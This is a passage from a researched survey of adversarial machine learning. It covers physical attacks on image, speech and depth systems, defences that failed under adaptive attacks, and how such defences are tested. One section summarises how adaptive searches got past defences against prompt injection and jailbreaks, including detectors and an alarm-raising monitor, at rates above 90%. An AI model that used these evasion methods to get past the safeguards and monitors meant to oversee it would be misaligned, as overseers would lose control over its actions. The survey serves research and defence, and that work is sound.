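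Fine perturbations can work better after printing if the attacker accounts for the printer. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary attacks failed after printing, but attacks that used the network's outputs on the printed pictures to guide the search often reduced its accuracy to zero.

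### Spectacle frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the problem for face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Altering a whole face in an image file by an average of 1.7 colour steps per pixel was enough to fool the network. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, which would obscure a change that small.

They therefore made large changes in a small area, the front of a pair of spectacles, which covered about 6.5% of the picture. They searched for one colour pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, moving the frames slightly at every step to allow for natural movement. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture poorly, and colours the printer could not reproduce. Printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

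Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, standing at a fixed distance from the camera. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In the untargeted attack, which they call dodging, the wearer only has to avoid recognition. It succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. The 80% result came from a man who needed larger, more conspicuous frames because his first pair never worked against one of the networks.

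Impersonating a chosen person was much less reliable. One researcher passed for the actor John Malkovich in every photograph, but another passed for the politician Colin Powell in only 16%. These rates also depend on how the system decides. The first researcher passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs when the system accepted the likeliest name, but in only 48% when it also required a minimum confidence.

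Anyone can see the frames, but Sharif and colleagues expect them to raise no suspicion because people commonly wear glasses, and the wearer can blame a failed match on chance. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous. The 2016 tests with real frames were white-box tests of networks the team had trained, not of a working access-control system. The team also reported impersonation against a commercial face-recognition product without knowing its internals.

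### Optimising over many views

The spectacles had to work on a set of similar photographs. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, generalised the idea to any range of conditions that an attacker can simulate. They call the method Expectation Over Transformation:

maximise E over t from T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ].

The terms are as follows:

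- x is the original picture or the colouring of an object's surface, and x′ is the altered version.
- T is the range of conditions that the attacker expects. Each t is one set of conditions from that range, such as a particular angle, distance and brightness, and t(x′) is the picture that the camera would then take.
- P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives the target label y for that picture.
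- The part after the minus sign measures how different the altered and original versions look under the same conditions. LAB is a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people, and λ sets how much this difference counts.
- E is the average over all the conditions in T.

No one can compute the average over every possible view, so at each step the attack draws a random sample of views, computes the gradient through the simulation and uses it to change x′. For objects, Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step.

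Because of the logarithm, a perturbation that works fairly well in every view scores higher than one that works perfectly in only one. Suppose there are two views. A perturbation that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in the other has an average logarithm of −2.31. One that gives it a probability of 0.5 in both views has a better average, −0.69.

The best-known result is a 3D-printed toy turtle designed so that Inception v3 would label it a rifle. The simulation used to design it covered every rotation, a range of distances and lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. In 100 photographs taken while walking around the turtle, the network labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs. The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly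 every time.

This robustness requires a larger perturbation. By the team's colour measure, the average change to simulated objects that had to fool the classifier from every side was about 100 times the average change to flat pictures. Athalye and colleagues say that some of their alterations are noticeable, though people can still tell what the object is. Someone who saw the turtle might notice odd markings but would have little reason to find them suspicious on a toy. The team tested only a classifier, and no vehicle, robot or product acted on its answer.

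### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker can alter a road sign but not the background behind it, and the distance between the sign and a car's camera changes as the car moves. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, confined the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign by adding a mask, a grid of ones and zeros, to the calculation. They also averaged over both real photographs of signs and simulated views, since a simulation may miss physical effects.

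The stickers were designed to look like graffiti or abstract art. Drivers can see them but probably pay them little attention, because they are used to vandalised signs. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments tested only the networks.

The team wanted the classifier to label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". In the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Black and white stickers arranged as abstract art produced the target label in all 15, and stickers that spelled out words in the style of graffiti did so in 10. In the drive-by test, a phone mounted on a car filmed the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour. The team classified every tenth frame, and the art stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of them. A full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign produced it in every frame tested.

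The car did not use the classifier's answers. The team had built the classifier themselves, using the 17 most common signs in an American collection, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With roughly random cropping, the average success rate for the art stickers fell to 70%, and to 60% on a second classifier.

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and the program that does this, a detector, searches the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that the sticker results didn't carry over to detectors. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their attack fooled detectors too. But a detector is only one component of the car's system, and fooling it in a high share of video frames doesn't show how often a car would fail to stop at a sign.

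### A patch for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the attacker start from a particular object. They computed a round sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen label wherever it appears:

maximise E over x, t, l of log P(y | A(p, x, l, t)).

Here p is the patch, and A pastes it into picture x at location l after applying a change t in size or rotation. The average also runs over different pictures, so the patch can't depend on any one background, and the attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance. In the demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

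The patch works better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object.

A passer-by would see the sticker, but Brown and colleagues suggested that people might take it for art. They also made a version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign, which kept much of the effect. They noted that many systems run with no one checking the inputs, a point that comes up again with the attacks on assistants. The printed sticker had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

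Later work made patches harder to see. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) hides a patch in a digital picture by placing it where texture conceals large changes. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a dotted, mostly transparent sticker on the camera lens rather than on the object, so someone inspecting the object would find nothing.

### Changing what a speech recogniser hears

Speech recognition is a harder target because the attacker usually wants a whole sentence, not just one label. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that divides each second of a recording into 50 frames and gives each character a probability in every frame. It then merges repeated characters and removes blanks. Many sequences of characters lead to the same sentence, so the loss function adds up the probabilities of all of them.

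For a recording x and target sentence t, the attack looks for a perturbation δ:

minimise |δ|² + c · loss(x + δ, t), with δ at least a set number of decibels quieter than x.

Whenever the attack finds a solution, it lowers the limit on loudness and searches again. Carlini and Wagner tried 10 target sentences on each of 100 recordings, and all 1,000 attacks produced the target transcription with every character right. On average the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its highest peak was about one thirty-fifth as large. They could also make music transcribe as speech, or speech as silence.

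A single gradient step, which often works on pictures, did not make the speech recogniser output a chosen sentence. Speech recognisers are less linear, so the gradient at the original recording soon stops showing how to change the audio. The finished attacks failed when played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, and even slight random noise in the file could undo them.

### Hiding beneath louder sounds

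The perturbations in these recordings were quiet, but people could still hear them. A limit on loudness applies equally to every moment and pitch, but human hearing is more sensitive at some than at others. A loud tone masks quieter tones at nearby frequencies, making them inaudible. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a similar effect in time, because the ear needs a moment to recover from a loud sound. MP3 files save space by discarding masked sounds, and an attacker can put a perturbation at the times and frequencies where masking would hide it.

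Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this using the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech-recognition toolkit, and succeeded in up to 98% of cases. Listeners who were asked to write down what they heard understood the original speech as well as before, and none made out the planted sentence. Parts of the Amazon Echo's software suggested that it also used Kaldi, but the team fed its files directly to the toolkit and did not attack an Echo.

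Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote masking into the objective:

minimise loss(f(x + δ), y) + α · average over k of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 ).

f is the recogniser and y the target sentence. For each narrow band of frequencies k, p(k) is the level of the perturbation and θ(k) is the level below which the original sound masks it. If the threshold in a band is 50 decibels, a perturbation of 45 adds nothing to the second term, while one of 53 adds 3. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack raises it when the recogniser gives the target sentence and lowers it when it keeps failing.

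The search worked badly when it used this whole formula from the start. Qin and colleagues therefore first found a quiet perturbation that fooled the recogniser, then adjusted it to fall below the thresholds. Their attack made Lingvo, a modern recogniser, output the target sentence every time, and a listening study supported their claim that the changes were effectively inaudible.

To make recordings that would work through a loudspeaker, they used the same averaging method as for the turtle, but averaged over simulated room echoes instead of camera angles. The recordings worked in simulated rooms, but the changes became easier to hear as the recordings became more robust. Another team had already played attacks through real loudspeakers, but only with phrases of two or three words, and in one case the perturbation was louder than the original recording. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust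 and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) later combined masking and simulated echoes in a single search and tested the results over the air and with listeners.

### Commands above the range of hearing

In 2017, two groups sent commands to voice assistants at frequencies above 20 kHz, which people cannot hear. The method exploits the microphone. The attacker takes a voice command v and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, giving the signal s = (1 + v) · cos(ωt), where ω sets the tone's frequency. An ideal microphone would reproduce s, and a filter would then remove it as too high. Real microphones also add a small amount of s², and

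s² = ½(1 + v)² + ½(1 + v)² · cos(2ωt).

The filter removes the second part, which is higher than the original tone. But ½(1 + v)² equals ½ + v + ½v², so the first part contains the command v at ordinary voice frequencies, which pass through the filter. *DolphinAtack* (2017) presented this method, and according to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), Siri, Google Now, Cortana and Alexa all carried out such commands.

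Researchers tested these attacks on whole products. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone 3 metres away and 80% on an Amazon Echo 2 metres away. Other researchers later extended the range to 7.6 metres with an array of ultrasonic speakers. Schönherr and colleagues note that an attacker has to tailor the signal to a particular microphone.

The microphone delivers a spoken command, and the recogniser interprets it correctly. The attack is close to the "perception oracle" of Zhang and colleagues, in which people and the model receive different things. A person in the room hears nothing and has no reason for suspicion until the device responds.

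### Stripes and distance

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and this shift, called the disparity, gives the distance. To find it, the software takes a small area in the left picture and looks for the best match in the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

d* = the shift d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d),

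where x is the position in the left picture. If the object has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n. Several shifts fit equally well, and the software may choose the wrong one.

With two cameras 0.3 metres apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance to an object in metres is 300 divided by the disparity in pixels. An object 7 metres away therefore has a disparity of about 43 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, a matching error of one stripe changes the disparity to about 53 or 33 pixels, which gives a distance of about 5.7 or 9.1 metres.

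In September 2026, the University of Florida announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* reported that a team led by Sara Rampazzi had found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers used both simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, which makes this stronger evidence about driving than the stop-sign tests, but the announcement gives no success rates.

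The team says that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* found that repeating a pattern may not be enough on its own. A plainly repeated patch 7 metres away was still estimated at 7.1 metres, so the attacker also had to optimise the pattern's structure. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers the whole object with a computed texture that blends it into the background. In tests with a full set of driving software, this led to missed obstacles and faulty route planning.

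Passers-by would see the stripes, but stripes are a common sight on fences. Rampazzi points out that ordinary repeated patterns can cause the same error without an attacker. Her team therefore changed the distance calculation so that the conventional software recognises a repeated pattern and avoids choosing a false match.

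## From 2017: failed defences and the rules for testing them

Researchers have published many defences against adversarial inputs, and other researchers have broken most of them, sometimes within months. The designers had usually tested their defence against existing attacks, and someone else then broke it with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Adversarial training has withstood such attacks better than any other defence for image classifiers, though its protection is only partial.

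### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and his co-authors had already trained networks on adversarial inputs from the fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave this kind of training a precise goal:

choose θ to minimise E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, θ is the network's weights, y the right label and L the loss. S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those within a budget of 8/255, and E is the average over the training pictures x. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The minimum outside is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each picture.

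Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. They attacked each batch of training pictures using the current weights, then updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. To check the approximation, they attacked individual pictures from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at different perturbations but reached almost the same loss. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, though a better perturbation may still exist.

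They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories. The table shows the accuracy of the adversarially trained network. Every attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.3% |
| Attack computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Attack computed on a separate adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
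| White-box attack, one step | 56.1% |
| White-box attack, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box attack, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the same network labels 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Adversarial training therefore lowered its accuracy on them by almost 8 points, and a white-box attacker could still fool the network more than half the time.

Adversarial training also takes far more computing. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for every weight update, and each step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly eight times as much work. The network also has to be larger, which, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, further increases the computing needed relative to ordinary training. Some small networks that could learn to classify ordinary pictures ended up giving every picture the same label when trained against a strong attack.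 Training against a one-step attack takes less computing, but when the attack was allowed to make large changes to the pictures, it produced networks that resisted that attack and had no protection against one with many steps.

The protection also covers only the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker slightly exceeded that budget.

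### Defences that hide the slope

A defence can also stop the usual attacks through gradient masking, which deprives them of a useful gradient. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, worked this way. The adversarial inputs still exist, so an attacker who finds another way to search for them will succeed.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the picture. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so a small change has no effect on the output and the computed slope is zero. An attack that relies on that slope will leave the picture unchanged, which makes the defence appear to work. But if the attacker raises the value from 118 to 126, it rounds to 128 instead of 112, and the network receives a change of 16, twice the change the attacker made.

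To get past such a defence, the attacker can calculate the output with the rounding in place but leave the rounding out when he calculates the slopes. If g is the rounding step and f the network, then g(x) is close to x, so he uses

slope of f(g(x)) ≈ slope of f, measured at the point g(x).

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The slopes are slightly wrong, but over many updates they still lead to an adversarial input. For defence steps that change the input more, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly.

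They used it in a study of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had all reported robustness to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The table lists four of them, with the accuracy under attack that their designers reported and the accuracy that remained after an adaptive attack.

| Defence | What it does to the picture | Reported | After adaptive attack |
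|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Removes pixels and fills them in, or rebuilds the picture from pieces of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a similar, more typical one | 46% | 9% |

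Thermometer encoding writes a brightness of 0.66 as 1111110000, which has no slopes for an attack to follow. In the designers' own tests, attacks transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack must have been failing. The final accuracy of 30% is well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding, because the network had trained against a weak attack and learned to resist only that.

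Random resizing gives the attacker a different slope each time. Its designers had dismissed an attack that covers many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with Expectation Over Transformation, the averaging method behind the toy turtle. PixelDefend runs a neural network many times in succession, so the slopes shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. The researchers again got past the defence by leaving the troublesome part out of the slope calculation.

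They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The two defences that did not mask gradients were Mądry's adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it, which kept only 15% at about half the budget.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 almost every new defence was published with a test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences to find out whether those tests were good enough. They got past all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had tried.

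One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture alters which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and each slope is valid only in a very small region. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slopes over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

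Other defences failed for more ordinary reasons. One passed its results through the function log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the gradients numerically unstable when computed. Removing the function was enough to break the defence. Another defence used so much randomness that it mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered pictures on any one attempt, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

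No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. The tester has to work out which part of a defence matters and attack it. Tramèr and colleagues also warned against relying on transferred attacks, because even the best usually succeed less than half the time and so can't show whether a model that appears to keep half its accuracy is really robust.

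### Detecting adversarial inputs

Many researchers have tried to build detectors for adversarial inputs, since rejecting such an input looks easier than labelling it correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six worked less well than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present, and all ten failed against attacks aimed at the detector.

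One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and detector together, they succeeded every time, and the average perturbation had to grow by only 10%. Another detector did well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 photographs it could catch 70% of attacks only by rejecting 40% of ordinary pictures. The detectors had learned to recognise features of the inputs that particular attacks produced, and an attacker can produce inputs without those features. One of the thirteen defences of 2020 was a detector with a reported detection rate of 71.4%, which an adaptive attack reduced to zero.

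Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection can't be much easier than classification. Suppose that a detector works for all perturbations up to a size ε. It labels the original picture correctly, and it either rejects each altered version or labels that correctly too. Such a detector can be turned into a robust classifier for perturbations up to ε/2:

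1. Take a picture that an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. There must be at least one, because the original is among them.
3. Output the detector's label for that picture. The picture is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is right.

The search in step 2 would take far too long to run, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it can be used to check whether a reported result is plausible. A detector that keeps 90% accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier that keeps 90% at 4/255, whereas the best known classifier trained without extra data kept about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than anyone had built. Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers' unlimited computing time is unlikely to explain this gap, because as far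 as anyone knows, a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing does, and the proof requires no additional data.

### How to test a defence

Athalye and colleagues turned their findings into rules for testers, and later work has mostly kept them:

- Attack the finished defence with an adaptive attack. If the designers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack.
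- Increase the budget until the attack succeeds every time. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label that reliably. If a model still appears robust at that point, the attack isn't working.
- Compare white-box with black-box attacks, and many-step attacks with one-step attacks. The better-informed or longer attack should win. If random guessing finds adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses, the gradients are probably masked.
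- Publish the code and the trained model, along with the exact budget and what the attacker is assumed to know, so that others can try to break the defence.

They also advise against artificially limiting the attacker's computing time. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the model is no more robust. Testers who run several attacks should count a picture as safe only if none of them fools the model. If two attacks each fool a model on 40 out of 100 pictures, but never on the same ones, its accuracy under attack is 20%, not 60%.

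A defence can pass every check for masked gradients and still mask them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* about defences that add random noise inside the network, whose designers had begun to treat passing the checklist as proof that gradients were not masked. In a recent survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) add that testers should report accuracy on ordinary inputs as well as under attack, and state how many queries a black-box attacker may make.

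### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Writing a new attack for every defence is slow, and the results are hard to compare. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. The tester has no settings to choose, so can't weaken the test by choosing badly. A picture counts as correctly labelled only if all four attacks fail on it.

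*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack to score its entries. The ranking excludes some types of model on which standard attacks are known to fail, such as those with zero gradients. Designers could still tune a defence to survive AutoAttack's four attacks, so the organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. A score is only an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a better attack can lower it.

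*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) gives the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 as 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures. That is far better than the 45.8% reached in 2017, but an attacker can still fool the best model on about a quarter of these tiny pictures. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the study date from 2024.

Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy these models lose on unaltered pictures, which papers on robustness rarely report. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% on CIFAR-10, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on the same unaltered pictures. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points. On ImageNet's larger photographs, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under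 attack, even though the attack budget was only 4/255.

### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label.

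Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. The output then stays the same for every perturbation whose straight-line (L2) size is less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

R is the certified radius. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

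R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between the two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the right side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the picture, or 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. A perturbation of 0.2 straight towards the boundary would leave about 68% of the copies on the right side, so the majority would still be correct, but a perturbation of 0.32 would tie the vote.

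A radius of 0.32 is small. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, each value can change by about 1.5 steps out of 255, compared with 8 in the usual test. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, each value can change by about a fifth of a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Zhang and colleagues note that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations that people can't see, and that the method needs a lot of extra computing. Adding more noise can increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to classify.

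The certificate guarantees that the label won't change within the radius, but not that the label is right. It applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the underlying network on its own. The system can only estimate the true probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Many harmless-looking changes are also outside the guarantee. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel usually exceeds the radius, and so does adding a sticker of any size. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack, which targets certified defences. It makes large but smooth changes to a picture so that the system gives the altered version a wrong label and certifies it. The theorem still holds, because the altered picture is outside the radius around the original.

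### Robust image encoders

Vision-language models need different protection than classifiers do, because an attacker can aim for any answer rather than one of ten labels. Most work so far has focused on protecting the image encoder, which turns the picture into an embedding. Many of these models use CLIP, an encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, put different encoders into LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, and attacked it with full access to its weights. The table gives average results for an untargeted attack at 8/255, the strongest they used. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the model's captions match human-written ones, and higher is better.

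| Encoder | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, attacked | Questions right, unaltered | Questions right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

FARE is CLIP with some adversarial training added afterwards. Its designers kept its embeddings close to CLIP's so that it could replace CLIP in an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction also limits how robust FARE can become. The large-scale encoder was trained adversarially from the start, on pictures and captions from the web, and LLaVA then learned to use its embeddings. With this encoder, LLaVA did almost as well on ordinary pictures and much better under attack, though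 attacks still cut its caption score by more than half.

Adversarial training of the language model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it cut the caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero.

They also tried adding random noise to each picture before an ordinary model processes it, a defence that takes less computation. This brought LLaVA with plain CLIP up to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged over the noise. But the gain disappeared against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so they recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know exactly how the system processes the picture.

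### Defences for language models

Research on language models has repeated many of these mistakes. Designers often test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose attack not adapted to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

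The automated attacks work in a loop. A program, often another language model, proposes candidate texts, tests them on the defended system, and uses those that come closest to the goal to write the next set. Gradients help less with text than with pictures, because text has no equivalent of a small change in brightness and changing one word can alter the answer unpredictably.

Several of the defences are meant to protect an agent from instructions planted in content it reads. Two of them add reminders to the model's input, either marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the outside content. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both defences. For a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early adversarial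 training on pictures, which also failed when the training attacks were weak or computed in advance.

Detectors did little better. The search got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine workplace notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary content. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers. Another defence runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95% when they did.

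These rates measure what the model did, not whether a user would have noticed. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand because models used as automatic judges can also be fooled. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A short program usually finds weaknesses in image classifiers better than a person can, but testing a language model's defence with automated attacks alone leaves out the strongest attacks.

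## From 2018: why models respond to changes that people overlook

Researchers know much more about how to make adversarial inputs than about why they work, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that there is still no agreed explanation. Near-linearity explains how small changes add up, but less linear networks have not proved more robust. Three broader explanations have competed since 2018: the geometry of high-dimensional data, real but fragile patterns in the data, and errors that arise in training. They are compatible, and experiments have shown that at least the last two causes occur.

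### The geometry of many dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) chose a task simple enough to analyse exactly. A network has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

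A gradient attack still found errors. It moved each point only along its own sphere, so the right answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this must happen to any classifier that gets even a small fixed share of the sphere wrong. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

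Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, as in the formula for the certified radius. The bound is small because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near its equator. Suppose the errors fill a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points. On an ordinary globe, the cap begins 98% of the way up from the equatorial plane to the pole. In 500 dimensions it begins about 10% of the way up, since 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10, and most points are a short step from it.

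On this task, then, the only way to move errors further away is to make fewer of them. For handwritten digits, by contrast, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry would have allowed a network about five times as robust, so something else must bring the errors closer.

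Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere either, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the theorem as a warning rather than a proof that robust image models are impossible. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes results showing that even a perfect classifier would have adversarial inputs if pictures were spread widely enough over all possible pixel values, but that these inputs are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region.

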